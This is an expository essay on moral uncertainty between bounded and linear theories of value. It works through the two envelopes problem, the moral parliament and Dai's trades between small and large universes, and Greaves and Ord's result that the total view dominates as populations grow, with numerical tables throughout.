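In Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, Brian Tomasik shows that moral uncertainty has the same structure as the two envelopes problem. He supposes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, and that a person is evenly unsure whether to weigh animals equally or by neurons. She can spare either two elephants or one human from pain. If helping the human counts as 1, helping the elephants is worth 2 or 1/2, an average of 1.25. If helping the elephants counts as 1, helping the human is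 worth 1/2 or 2, which also averages 1.25. Each option therefore has the higher expected value when the other is used as the unit.

The same thing happens if k is equally likely to be 1 or 1/R. A person with equal credence in the bounded and linear views can calculate expected value in bounded units, where a linear unit is worth either 1 or 10⁻²⁰, which averages about 0.5. She can also use linear units, where a bounded unit is worth either 1 or 10²⁰, which averages about 5 × 10¹⁹.

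| | Sum in bounded units | Sum in linear units |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed common-sense utopia | 0.8 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0.001% chance of a best feasible future | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 7.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Guaranteed best feasible future | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 7.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Break-even chance of the utopia | 3.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.27 |

Her credences are the same in both columns, but she should take the gamble in bounded units, where the linear view outweighs the bounded one, and the utopia in linear units, where the bounded view outweighs the linear one.

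An average of exchange rates assumes that one side stays fixed. Summing in bounded units treats the bounded view's stakes as known and the linear view's as uncertain, and summing in linear units does the opposite. Tomasik thinks this is harmless when the uncertainty is about facts. Someone who values only the firing of certain neurons, and has studied humans but not elephants, can treat human happiness as known and average over the possible amounts of elephant happiness. But if she is unsure which of two value functions is right, she could multiply either one by 1,000 without changing the choices it supports. In his example, doing so reverses the verdict, with the human now scoring 500.5 and the elephants 251. He concludes that any such average is arbitrary.

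*The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* accepts that Tomasik is right about some kinds of averaging, but argues that his worry doesn't apply to the Moral Weights Project, which estimates how much animals' welfare matters relative to humans'. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* proposes always fixing the unit by the moral weight of a human. Doing the same here would mean giving a human life today the same value on the bounded and linear views, which is slope matching. The case for that is fairly good, since both views can value a present life for the same reasons and differ only about adding more and more lives.

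A universal scale would also remove the paradox, because the person could then say which theory's stakes she is unsure of. If she is certain of the linear view's place on the scale and unsure only whether the bounded view is amplified, the sum in linear units is the right one. But highly amplified theories then become very important. A bounded view with its stakes multiplied by 10²⁰ can matter as much as the linear view even at fairly low credence, and so can a linear view amplified by the same factor. Her credence must fall quickly enough as the amplification rises to keep the sum finite.

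### A chain through a view bounded only above

A third theory can sometimes make two others comparable. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Abel, who is unsure whether only pleasure is valuable, only achievement is, or both are. He is certain how to trade pleasure against achievement if both are valuable, so he can use that rate to compare the pleasure-only theory with the achievement-only theory. Beth has the same doubts, but she is certain that pleasure and achievement are incomparable if both are valuable. She can reasonably think that the two single-value theories are incomparable too.

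Moorhouse and MacAskill built a chain of this kind in 2025 for the three views in their illustration, with the asymmetric view (bounded only above) linking the unbounded view to the symmetric one (bounded above and below).

The first link is between the unbounded and asymmetric views. Both are linear in bads and agree on every choice that involves only bads, so a given amount of suffering seems equally bad on both. A further argument is that, as the asymmetric view's ceiling is lowered, the view approaches strict negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering matters, and suffering is plausibly as bad on that theory as on ordinary utilitarianism.

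The second link is between the asymmetric and symmetric views, which give the same answers in every choice between good futures. Any reason to put the ceiling in a particular place seems to apply equally to both views, so the distance from zero to the ceiling should be the same on both.

To make the worst feasible future equally bad on the unbounded and asymmetric views in their illustration, one multiplies the unbounded view by 10,000.

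| | Unbounded, rescaled | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −10,000 | −10,000 | −1 |

With equal credence in the three views, the break-even chance for a common-sense utopia is 2.6/10,002, or about 0.00026. It was 0.53 when extinction and the best feasible future had the same values on every view. The chain makes the utopia worth 1 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the others, which is nearly the same effect as slope matching, although neither link involves small gains.

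Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare two strategies. A safety-focused option has a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An upside-focused option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If the near-best future and the dystopia take the values of the best and worst feasible futures, the chain gives the safety-focused option an average value of about 167 and the upside-focused option about 1,667, or about ten times as much. When all three views instead match at extinction and the best feasible future, the averages are 0.53 and −333, which makes the upside-focused option far worse than extinction.

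The first link is the weaker one. Tomasik describes Jim, who has a mostly happy life and then dies painfully of cancer. On traditional utilitarianism, his happiness is worth +10 and his suffering −1. A weak negative utilitarian, who gives suffering extra weight but still values happiness, thinks the suffering outweighs the happiness ten to one. She could value them at +10 and −100, or at +0.1 and −1. With equal credence in the two theories, Jim's life is worth −40.5 on the first pair of numbers and about +4 on the second. Strict negative utilitarianism, the limiting case, avoids this ambiguity because it gives happiness no value, so only suffering can be matched. But an asymmetric view with a ceiling well above zero is more like the weak version. A person could match it to the unbounded view at the ceiling instead, and conclude that suffering is worse on the asymmetric view.

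Comparing the two theories through a series of intermediate views wouldn't help. Suppose the series starts with a bounded view whose saturation scale, 10²⁰ s, is so large that the view is practically linear for any feasible future, and each later view has half the saturation scale of the one before. Neighbouring views are very similar, but at every step a person still has to match either the slopes or the ceilings. Each choice makes only a factor of 2 difference, but it takes about 66 steps to reach s, so together the choices can make a difference of about 10²⁰.

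### The sceptics

Ittay Nissan-Rozen gives the most general sceptical argument. If a theory is only a ranking of gambles, its unit is arbitrary, and it is meaningless to say that a unit on one theory is larger than a unit on another. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this argument would also rule out comparisons people easily understand, such as the one between Laura's old view that stealing from big corporations is mildly wrong and her new view that it is outrageous. They also think that a theory includes an account of why its rankings are right, so two theories can differ even if their rankings are the same.

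Brian Hedden considers average and total utilitarianism, on which people should maximise average and total happiness respectively. He argues that however we fix the units, the average theory dominates choices about small increases in population and the total theory dominates choices about large ones. The bounded and linear views behave in much the same way. If they match at one galaxy, far more is at stake on the bounded view in a choice about one planet, and far more is at stake on the linear view in a choice about a million galaxies. Hedden thinks such results show that comparing the theories in this way is misguided.

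MacAskill and colleagues answer with the example of the first atomic test, before which Edward Teller raised the possibility that the blast would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any estimate of whether to go ahead, but nobody would have concluded that the end of the world must therefore be less bad. Similarly, a person shouldn't lower k just because the linear view would otherwise dominate. This is right if there is a true exchange rate, but it doesn't help anyone find that rate.

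Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues for the stronger claim that, on very minimal definitions of a moral theory, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and any theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty must have pathological results. If he is right, this also counts against other approaches, such as acting on one's favourite theory. His argument threatens expected choiceworthiness as a general rule more than the narrower calculation here. The bounded and linear formulas give every feasible future a finite value, so their weighted sum exists for any k, and the difficulty is in choosing k.

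Carr is more hopeful. She calls the lack of a common unit the "easy problem" because she thinks there are good prospects of solving it. She favours an approach without separate theories, in which a person spreads her credence directly over how choiceworthy each option really is and picks the option with the highest average. For someone unsure whether value has a ceiling, the difficulty then lies in forming those credences, because she has to place the utopia and the best feasible future on a single scale. If she does so by imagining that each view is true in turn, she has to choose k again.

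Her main concern is with theories that rank options without measuring how much better one is than another. She represents such a theory with a set of value functions instead of a single one. The same idea can be applied to the exchange rate, k. Suppose k is indeterminate between 10⁻²⁰ and 1, and an agent with equal credence in the two views must choose between a guaranteed utopia and a gamble that leads to a best feasible future if it succeeds and extinction if it fails. The gamble is better for every k in that range if its chance of success is above 0.4, and worse for every k in that range if its chance is below 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰. For chances in between, including 0.001%, the answer depends on k, and a permissive decision rule allows either option. If k could be any positive number, the upper limit rises to 0.8, and the agent has to take the gamble only when it is better on both views.

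## 2009 to 2024: A parliament of theories and trades between small and large universes

Every method so far has needed an exchange rate between bounded and linear value, and philosophers have not agreed on how to find it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested a method that doesn't need one in *Moral Uncertainty – towards a solution?*, a blog post about his joint work with Ord. Each moral theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to a person's credence in the theory. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote, and the person does whatever the parliament decides.

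A plain majority vote would give all the power to any theory with more than half the credence, and its delegates would have no reason to bargain. So the delegates act as if the vote were a lottery in which each option's chance of winning is its share of the votes. That gives even a large majority a reason to offer concessions. The parliament actually always takes the option with the most votes, but the delegates don't know this.

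In Bostrom's example, someone has 90% credence in moral egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. She would live mostly for herself, but might donate part of her income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would give up influence on other issues to win on this one.

The same thing could happen between bounded and linear views. Suppose someone has 10% credence in the linear view, and her parliament has two issues to settle: how humanity uses its first 10s of resources (where s is the saturation scale), and how it uses the rest, about 10²⁰ s in the running example. On the bounded view, the second issue accounts for less than a ten-thousandth of all possible value. On the linear view, the first accounts for about one part in 10¹⁹. If the bounded delegates decide the first issue and the linear delegates decide the second, both groups get almost everything they care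 about, and nobody has to convert one view's units of value into the other's. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, add that a theory can't gain power overall by treating more decisions as high-stakes, since its number of delegates depends only on credence. The linear view therefore can't dominate when credence in it is low.

Trading works much less well when there is nothing to swap. In a 2014 discussion, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a commenter imagined a parliament with a single decision to make. On one theory, option A is vastly worse than option B, while on the other, which is slightly more probable, A is a tiny bit better. The parliament would apparently choose A, the same mistake Lockhart's principle leads to when there are only two options. Another commenter suggested that the delegates should bargain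 behind a veil of ignorance, before they know which decisions will come up.

Bostrom called the parliament a metaphor and didn't think it was exactly correct. He wanted to forbid blackmail between delegates but hadn't fully worked out what counts as blackmail, and he had no rule for setting the agenda. Later writers have proposed formal rules for the bargaining and voting.

### Tom and Eve

In 2014 Wei Dai, a programmer who writes about decision theory, noticed that the delegates could also make deals about universes of different sizes. People used to think that our universe might support unlimited computation. Dai wrote that cosmologists' best guess was now that life and deliberate computation will become impossible after a finite time, limiting the total to something like 10¹²⁰ operations.

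He imagined two people who, a few years earlier, thought there was a 50% chance that the universe could support only 10¹²⁰ operations and a 50% chance that it could support at least 3^^^3. (3^^^3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes.) Tom is a total utilitarian who hardly discounts the future. Eve is an egoist who discounts it steeply. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe turns out to be small, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be large.

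Eve gains $450,000 on average. Tom loses the same amount on average, but he is happy with the deal, because extra money could raise the chance that humanity's future goes well, and a good future is worth far more to him in the large universe. If the value of a dollar to Tom is proportional to the number of operations, he gains whenever

0.5 × 100,000 × (large universe) > 0.5 × 1,000,000 × (small universe),

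that is, whenever the large universe is more than ten times the size of the small one. With Dai's numbers, which he made up for illustration, Tom would take the deal even if Eve offered him a single cent.

Tom and Eve's trade could also happen between delegates in one person's parliament. The delegates who care about astronomical waste (the loss of value when most of the universe's resources go unused) would have traded their votes in small universes for more votes in large ones. We seem to live in a small universe, so if Dai had been running a parliament since before the news from cosmology, delegates who care little about astronomical waste would now control it.

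However, Dai found that he still cared about astronomical waste, even when he imagined being certain of the 10¹²⁰ figure. Either he had no parliament back then or its delegates weren't clever enough to make the deals. He asked whether he should act as if the deals had been made, and whether his delegates should make such deals from now on, since the size of the universe is still uncertain.

Under Dai's trade, the linear view loses influence when the universe turns out to be smaller than it might have been, whereas under range normalisation it loses weight when the universe turns out to be bigger than expected.

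### Replies to Dai

The obvious response is that the parliament is a bad model of how people should think. Dai said that the trade had made him more sceptical of it, but that other approaches to moral uncertainty might have the same problem. A person whose theories can trade gets his conclusion, while a person whose theories can't trade is likely to sometimes choose B over A even though every theory she has credence in ranks A at least as high.

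Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, calls an option Pareto dominated if another option is better on one view and at least as good on the other. In his example of a trade within one person, Alex wants to fly from Boston to Paris but worries about the carbon emissions. A friend suggests that he could fly and pay to offset twice the emissions, which is better for him than staying at home and also better for the climate.

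Dai's trade is different because it is a bet on the size of the universe. Before the size is known, making the deal has a higher expected value on both views than making no deal. If the universe turns out to be small, keeping the deal is good on the bounded view and bad on the linear one, so breaking it is no longer worse on every theory. The rule against choosing an option that is worse on every theory therefore supports making the deal beforehand. It doesn't show that a person who never made the deal should act as if she had.

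Dai considered using updateless decision theory here, under which a person follows the policy she would have chosen before learning about her situation. One commenter knew of no specific argument against this, but pointed out that the conclusion is counterintuitive, the theory may be wrong, and nobody knows what its mathematics would imply for humans.

Another commenter questioned whether someone in a large universe could keep her side of the trade. People who sacrifice much of their standard of living may work badly for years. If so, she can't give much more to the long-term future than she would have anyway, so there is no reason to give less to it in a small universe.

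The same commenter thought that ordinary reasoning already leads in Dai's direction. A philanthropist who plans to split her money equally between the near term and the long term should give more to the long term if she learns that the universe is vast, and more to the near term if she learns that it is small. This is sensible, but the effect is often much weaker than that of the trade. If the two views count small gains equally, the linear view already dominates at 10²⁰ s, so learning that humanity can't use 10⁴⁰ s has almost no effect. The trade can leave the linear view with no influence.

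Another dispute was about whether our universe is small. A commenter thought it was almost certainly infinite, because observers would be much more common in infinite universes. The reply was that the accelerating expansion of space puts about 92% of the observable universe out of our reach, which matters because the trade depends on how much humanity can affect.

### When the parliament meets

Dai's argument requires a parliament that makes deals about the distant future and keeps them. One commenter pointed out that the model has a problem with time however it is set up. If the parliament decides only the next action, and its members get new votes for the next choice, they can't trade votes now for votes later, and every theory may end up worse off than it could have been. If the parliament decides everything once, for the person's whole life, the model becomes even harder to use. The commenter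 leaned towards the second version.

Newberry and Ord describe the same dilemma. Separate decisions can add up to a sequence that every theory ranks below another available one. A single omnibus decision avoids this, but is so complex that it gives little or no practical guidance. They recommend convening the parliament for the kinds of decision where it seems natural, such as those with serious moral stakes and well-defined options. Under that rule, a person would have convened it on the size of the universe only if she saw that as such a decision.

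If the delegates bargain only once, it is also hard to account for what someone later learns about ethics. Suppose she had 5% credence in the linear view when her delegates supposedly traded away their votes, and good arguments have since raised it to 40%. If the old deal binds all linear delegates, those arguments can't affect what she does in our universe. If it binds only the original 5%, the linear view regains most of the influence it traded away. The commenter's best answer was that the delegates should bargain over policies that cover every way the credences could change, with each weighted by its probability, though the commenter admitted that this is even messier. Nobody could write such a policy down, although it would be better than either simple rule.

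The question then got little attention from philosophers. When richard_ngo (2019) asked for work on the model in *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, Dai called his problem "a central open problem" both for the parliament and for moral uncertainty in general. John Maxwell suggested giving all the delegates the same discount rate, which would stop deals based on Eve's impatience, but he suspected that similar problems could return in another form. Bounded and linear views do raise a similar problem. Even if neither view discounts the future, they can trade because value levels off with resources on one view and not on the other.

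### Larks's extension

In 2024 the pseudonymous writer Larks applied the idea to people as well as universes. The theories' delegates bargain behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing how much influence the person they guide will have. A shop assistant's choices matter as much as a president's on a deontological theory, which is mainly concerned with each person keeping the moral rules, but the president's matter far more on an aggregative theory, which adds up welfare across the world.

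In Larks's example, people's impact follows a log-normal distribution, in which most people have little and a few have a great deal. The least influential 75% of people account for 75% of what matters on the deontological theory, but only about 38% of expected impact. If the two theories start with equal influence over everyone, each gets half of what it could have. If the deontological theory instead guides the bottom 75% and the aggregative theory guides the top 25%, the deontological theory gets 75% and the aggregative theory about 62%. Most people would then mainly follow rules against lying and stealing, while leaders would employ economists and maximise total welfare.

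Larks measures what a theory has at stake by raising each person's impact to some power and adding up the results. The power is 0 for the deontological theory, 1 for the aggregative one, and could be ½ for a theory in between. The lower the power, the more a theory's delegates should prefer influence over many ordinary people to influence over a few important ones.

The same reasoning applies to universes of different sizes. On a bounded view, all universes big enough to bring humanity close to the ceiling matter about equally, which corresponds to a power of 0. On a linear view, a universe matters in proportion to its size. Larks imagines delegates who know all the facts of logic and metaphysics but no physics, so they can't tell whether the universe within humanity's reach is infinite. The aggregative delegates might then give up all their influence in finite universes to control the infinite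 ones. We seem to be in a finite universe, so Larks concludes that aggregative theories should have less influence over us. This conclusion concerns only influence, because finding out that the universe is small is no evidence that value is bounded.

Whether the linear view would lose all its influence depends, as Larks notes, on bargaining power. In a simple case we can work this out. Let q be the chance, before any physics, that the universe is vast, and let c be the credence in the linear view. The linear delegates begin with a share c of the influence in both the small and the vast universe, and the bounded delegates have the rest. If influence in either universe is equally valuable on the bounded view, the bounded delegates will give up their whole share of the vast one only for a share of the small one of at least

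q(1 − c) / (1 − q).

The linear delegates can give up at most c in the small universe. The trade requires c or more when q is at least c, so they then give up everything they have there. If q is less than c, they can keep up to (c − q)/(1 − q). The table shows the best terms they could get if c is 0.3.

| Prior chance of a vast universe (q) | Linear view's influence in the small universe | Linear view's influence in the vast universe |
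|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 1 |

If the vast universe is big enough, the linear delegates would accept much worse terms. Even at q = 0.01, bounded delegates who bargained hard could take all of the linear view's influence in the small universe. So the outcome depends on how likely the vast universe was and how well each side bargains, and hardly at all on the vast universe's size, as long as it is much larger than the small one.

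Larks asks whether this is unfair to the aggregative theories, and replies that their delegates badly want the trade. If anything, the other theories may have grounds for complaint, because they could lose all their influence in infinite universes.

### The 2025 footnote

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, on the most plausible ways of comparing theories, more is at stake on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones, so the unbounded view should drive most choices between good futures. In a footnote, they mention a possible reply, citing Larks. Someone who knew nothing about the actual world would want unbounded views to have the most influence in worlds where it is possible to create far more value than in this one. On this approach, they write, unbounded views should have "very little influence on what we do in this world".

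The footnote greatly affects how demanding a person's standard is. With equal credence in the two views, matched at the best feasible future, the break-even chance of a common-sense utopia was 0.40. If the linear view has traded away all its influence here, she acts on her bounded view alone, and the break-even chance rises to 0.8, so the utopia counts as mostly-great.

She can reach nearly the same result without delegates by fixing the scale with her prior, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend. Suppose she begins with even odds that humanity could use 10²⁰ s or 10⁴⁰ s, and sets the scale so that both views have the same expected range. If she then learns that the true figure is 10²⁰ s, the best feasible future is worth 1 on the bounded view and 2 × 10⁻²⁰ on the linear one. So anyone who dislikes Dai's conclusion should also worry about fixing the scale with a prior.

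### What the argument needs

Both versions need a prior over the sizes the universe could have had. Dai could appeal to beliefs that people had held, but the 50% was his own invention. Larks's prior is set before any knowledge of physics, so no observation could show whether a vast universe deserved a chance of 50% or one in a billion. At one in a billion, the linear delegates could trade for control of the vast universe and still keep nearly all of their influence here, if they got good terms. There may also be no largest possible universe, and then the linear delegates could always do better by moving their votes to a larger one. The same problem affects any rule that averages over a prior with a heavy tail. Larks adds that delegates for a theory on which value rises exponentially with size might outbid the linear delegates for the largest universes, if anyone gives that theory much credence.

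A person also has to be confident that she is in a small universe. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai (2018) accepted that a total utilitarian might reject his trade, and looked for value beyond our universe instead. We might be living in a simulation run from a much richer universe, and our descendants might be able to leave it or affect what happens outside. Dai didn't know whether acting on such possibilities would be the kind of mistake that lets a stranger extort money by promising vast rewards. But if the linear delegates traded away only their votes in small universes, they would keep their votes on any choice that might affect a larger one.

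The hardest step to justify is honouring a deal that nobody made. A homeowner who would have bought fire insurance last year, if anyone had offered it, doesn't owe the premium now that her house hasn't burned down. Updateless decision theory implies that in some cases like this she should pay, so people who accept it have a reason to give the linear view less influence in a small universe. The case for doing so is also stronger if small and vast universes both exist and people in the vast ones reason the same way. Linear views then gain influence in the vast universes because people reduce it in the small ones. If the vast universe was only ever a possibility, the linear view loses influence in the small one and gains nothing in return.

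The deal Dai proposed for the future avoids this objection. Someone who is still unsure how much humanity can reach could decide today to follow her bounded view if the answer turns out to be small and her linear view if it turns out to be vast. That would be a real agreement, with a higher expected value on both views than no agreement. She would still have to keep it after learning the answer, when breaking it would be better on one of the two views.

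## 2017: How the linear view takes over as the numbers grow

Many people who are unsure whether value has a ceiling will prefer to choose a common scale and maximise expected choiceworthiness on it, without deals or delegates. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) examines this approach when a great many lives are at stake. A population axiology is a theory of which populations are better than others. The best known is the total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being. Greaves and Ord showed that in several kinds of choice, the total view determines which option this approach favours once the numbers are large enough, however small a person's credence in that view.

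People have good reason to be unsure which theory is right. The total view implies that for any population of very happy people, there is a better and much larger one in which every life is barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. Philosophers have spent decades looking for a theory that avoids it, but a series of impossibility theorems shows that every such theory has some other consequence that is hard to accept.

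### The rival theories

Greaves and Ord compare the theories below. In the formulas, a population has n people, whose average well-being is w.

| Theory | Value of the population |
|---|---|
| Total | n·w |
| Average | w |
| Variable value | w·g(n) or f(w)·g(n), where g rises more and more slowly towards a ceiling |
| Presentism | Total well-being of the people who exist now or existed in the past |
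| Necessitarianism | Total well-being of the people who will exist whichever option the agent picks |
| Critical level | n·(w − α), where α is a fixed level of well-being |

The variable value views, which Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983, are closely related to the bounded view. Suppose every life has a well-being of 1, and g(n) = 1 − exp(−n/m) for some fixed number of people m. The value of the population is then given by the bounded formula, with people in place of resources and m in place of the saturation scale s, while the total view is linear in n. So the disagreement between the bounded and linear views is a special case of the one Greaves and Ord studied.

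They leave out theories that rank outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another, theories that rank outcomes in circles or leave some incomparable, and theories on which an outcome's value depends on whether it is the actual one.

They assume only that the common scale sets some exchange rate between the theories, whatever its value, and that this rate stays the same as the population grows.

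### Why the total view wins in the limit

Suppose N people exist with average well-being a, and the agent could add one more person whose life is worth living but whose well-being, b, is below average. On the total view, adding this person is an improvement of b, however large N is. On the average view, it is a loss of (a − b)/(N + 1), which shrinks towards zero as N grows. The loss on the variable value views shrinks too, because the average barely moves and g is already close to its upper bound. On presentism and necessitarianism, the extra life makes no difference, since the new person doesn't exist yet and will exist only if the agent adds them.

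For example, let a be 50 and b be 10, and give the agent 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view. If a point counts the same on both views, the extra life adds 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 through the total view and subtracts 0.99 × 40/(N + 1) through the average view, so adding it is better once there are more than 395 people. If a point on the average view counts a million times as much, the threshold rises to about 396 million people. A different exchange rate moves the threshold but can't remove it.

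Variable value views appeal to people who think that adding such a below-average life makes things better in a small population and worse in a large one. Greaves and Ord point out that someone who splits her credence between the total and average views, or among all the theories they consider at this stage, gets the opposite pattern.

Their other two cases differ because the stakes on the total view rise with the number of possible future people, while the stakes on the opposing theories stay within a fixed limit. In one case, an action would make present people slightly better off but increase the risk of human extinction. In the other, present people can pay to settle other planets.

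All three cases fit one inequality. For n people, let D(n) be the amount by which an option is better on the total view, and let M(n) be the most by which it is worse on any other theory, both on the common scale. With credence c in the total view, the option's expected advantage is at least

c·D(n) − (1 − c)·M(n).

In the extinction and settlement cases, D(n) grows without limit while M(n) stays bounded. In the case of one extra person, D(n) stays at b and M(n) falls to zero. So in all three cases, for any c above 0, the advantage is positive once n is large enough. Greaves and Ord add that a larger population only strengthens this result, so the ranking never switches back.

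In the extinction and settlement cases, a theory can avoid this only if it says the option gets worse without limit as n grows. When the choice is about one extra person, a loss that stays the same as n grows can be enough. The "Reverse Total View", which gives every outcome the negative of its value on the total view, would qualify, though Greaves and Ord call it completely implausible. The bounded view in the running example can't qualify, because its values all lie between 0 and 1 and it never counts extra resources as a loss.

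Critical-level views are the one serious exception. On these, adding a person is an improvement only if her well-being is above α. Greaves and Ord imagine 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical-level view. An extra person with well-being w then contributes

0.4w + 0.1(w − α) = 0.5(w − α/5),

which is what she would contribute if the agent had 50% credence in a single view with a critical level of α/5. So, strictly speaking, a blended critical-level view takes over. If the extra lives were mediocre and the blended level high, it would be a view on which a larger population is worse. That is unlikely to matter for the linear view in the running example, which counts only resources put to their best use.

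### Two cases with numbers

The theorem concerns a limit, so it doesn't show whether real populations are large enough for the linear view to take over. Greaves and Ord test this for someone who divides her credence between the total view and a person-affecting theory such as presentism, assuming that a benefit to a living person counts equally on both views.

In the extinction case, they suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people per century, each living for a hundred years. The present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. If future lives are as good as present ones, 10,000 generations are at stake, so the reduction is worth 10,000/100,000 = 0.1 of a generation's well-being on the total view. Subtracting the sacrifice of 0.001 leaves 0.099. On the person-affecting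 theory, only the loss of 0.001 counts. The stakes are therefore 99 times as high on the total view, and the sacrifice is worth making if the person's credence in that view is above 1%.

For settlement, they suppose that humanity could reach 100,000 planets, about one in a million of those in our galaxy. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. In units of one generation on Earth, this comes to

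100,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10 million.

The loss is a 10% lower quality of life for a hundred years, or 0.1. The gain on the total view is 100 million times as large, so a credence of about one in 100 million in that view is enough to justify the loss.

Greaves and Ord say that the total view would still win at any remotely reasonable credence with only ten settlements lasting a thousand years each. This is slightly overstated. Ten such settlements are worth 5 generations, about 50 times the cost, so the total view needs a credence of about 2%, while Greaves and Ord elsewhere suggest 1% as a reasonable minimum. Someone with a 1% credence would keep her money in this smaller case, so the result depends on space settlement being vast.

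### The mixture of bounded and linear value

The same reasoning can be applied directly to the bounded and linear views. With credence c in the linear view and exchange rate k, a future that puts x resources to their best use has the value

V(x) = (1 − c)(1 − exp(−x/s)) + c·k·x/s.

The bounded part can never exceed 1 − c. The linear part has no such limit, and it is larger than 1 − c once

x > s(1 − c)/(c·k).

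With k = 1 and c = 1%, this happens at 99s. Beyond that point, most of a future's value comes from a view the person thinks is 99% likely to be false.

Choices about a little more or a little less depend on the slopes of the two parts, and the linear part takes the lead there much sooner. The next unit of resources adds more through the linear part than through the bounded part once

x > s·ln[(1 − c)/(c·k)],

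where ln is the natural logarithm. With k = 1 and c = 1%, this is only 4.6s. The table gives both crossover points for several credences, along with the break-even chance of a common-sense utopia, when k = 1 and R is the placeholder of 10²⁰.

| Credence in the linear view | Linear part passes the bounded ceiling at | Linear part adds more at the margin beyond | Break-even chance of the utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
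| 50% | 1s | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 10% | 9s | 2.2s | 8.8 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1% | 99s | 4.6s | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| One in a million | 1,000,000s | 14s | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ s | 46s | 0.4 |

The linear part accounts for most of the value of a best feasible future at any credence in the linear theory above about 10⁻²⁰. For the utopia to count as mostly-great, that credence has to be below 6 × 10⁻²¹, and hardly anyone could claim a credence that low in a serious moral theory.

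The marginal crossover depends heavily on the exponential formula, which flattens very quickly. If the bounded value were x/(x + s) instead, the marginal crossover would be at about 9s for a credence of 1% and about 10¹⁰ s for a credence of 10⁻²⁰. The point at which the linear part passes the bounded ceiling is the same for any curve with that ceiling.

Greaves and Ord discuss an extreme case that helps explain why credence matters so little here. Suppose someone has 99.9% credence in a theory on which all options are equally good and splits the rest evenly between two other theories. She should choose as if she had 50% credence in each of those two, because the first theory adds the same amount to every option. The bounded view is nearly such a theory for futures larger than about 10s, because it puts them all practically at its ceiling.

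### Where the takeover fails

The linear part outweighs the bounded ceiling somewhere within humanity's reach only if

c·k·R > 1 − c.

Greaves and Ord can allow any fixed k because their populations grow without limit, but humanity's resources are limited, so if k is small enough the linear view never takes over. For this to happen at 1% credence and R = 10²⁰, k has to be above about 10⁻¹⁸. Choosing k is the disputed problem of putting the theories on a common scale, and the break-even chance varies enormously with the choice. With k = 10⁻¹⁵, for instance, the utopia's break-even chance at 1% credence is about 0.0008, which is low but far above 10⁻¹⁹.

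Range normalisation over feasible futures sets k at 1/R, so the condition reduces to c > 1 − c, and the linear view leads only if it has more than half the credence. This method also violates the fixed-scale requirement, because k shrinks as the future grows. Greaves and Ord accept that their practical results depend on a fixed scale, and say that "all bets are off" if a person compares theories only by the structure of their values, as range normalisation does. Overpowering, their word for swamping, can still happen under some methods of this kind, but they omit the details because they consider them messy.

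A small reach ratio has a similar effect. If R were 50, with k = 1 and c = 1%, the linear part of a best feasible future would be 0.5 and the bounded part would be 0.99. The utopia would have a break-even chance of 0.81/1.49, or about 0.54, and would count as mostly-great.

The linear view also fails to take over when everything at stake is smaller than s. For example, the choice might be between a guaranteed civilisation of size 0.4s and a 45% chance of one of size s, with extinction otherwise. The gamble is better on the linear view, by 0.45 to 0.40, while the guarantee is better on the bounded view, by 0.33 to 0.28. These differences are almost the same size, so with k = 1 the gamble wins only if the credence in the linear view is above about 0.47. In choices like this, maximising expected choiceworthiness comes close to following whichever view has the higher credence.

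But the linear view can dominate even when the effects of a choice are small. If humanity is already certain to use 10s, adding another 0.1s is worth 0.1 on the linear view and about 0.000004 on the bounded one. The same happens when one person joins a very large population. So for a civilisation already well past s, the linear view would determine even minor choices about growth.

### For the total view, or against the method?

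Greaves and Ord's result describes what follows from combining some credence in the total view with one rule for acting under uncertainty. It isn't a reason to believe the total view. Anyone who can't accept the consequences has to give up the credence or the rule. Greaves and Ord think giving up the credence is less plausible, because the total view is a natural extension of how most people compare populations of equal size and a sizeable minority of specialists accept it.

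They agree that swamping is sometimes a good reason to reject a rule. If someone is more than 99.9999% sure that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely bad, a tiny credence that it is sufficiently good shouldn't settle what she does. They also discuss Nick Bostrom's case of Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises to use secret powers to return any finite benefit the victim names. Expected utility theory seems to require handing over the wallet. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) traces fanaticism under moral uncertainty to the same problem, which maximising expected choiceworthiness inherits from expected value theory.

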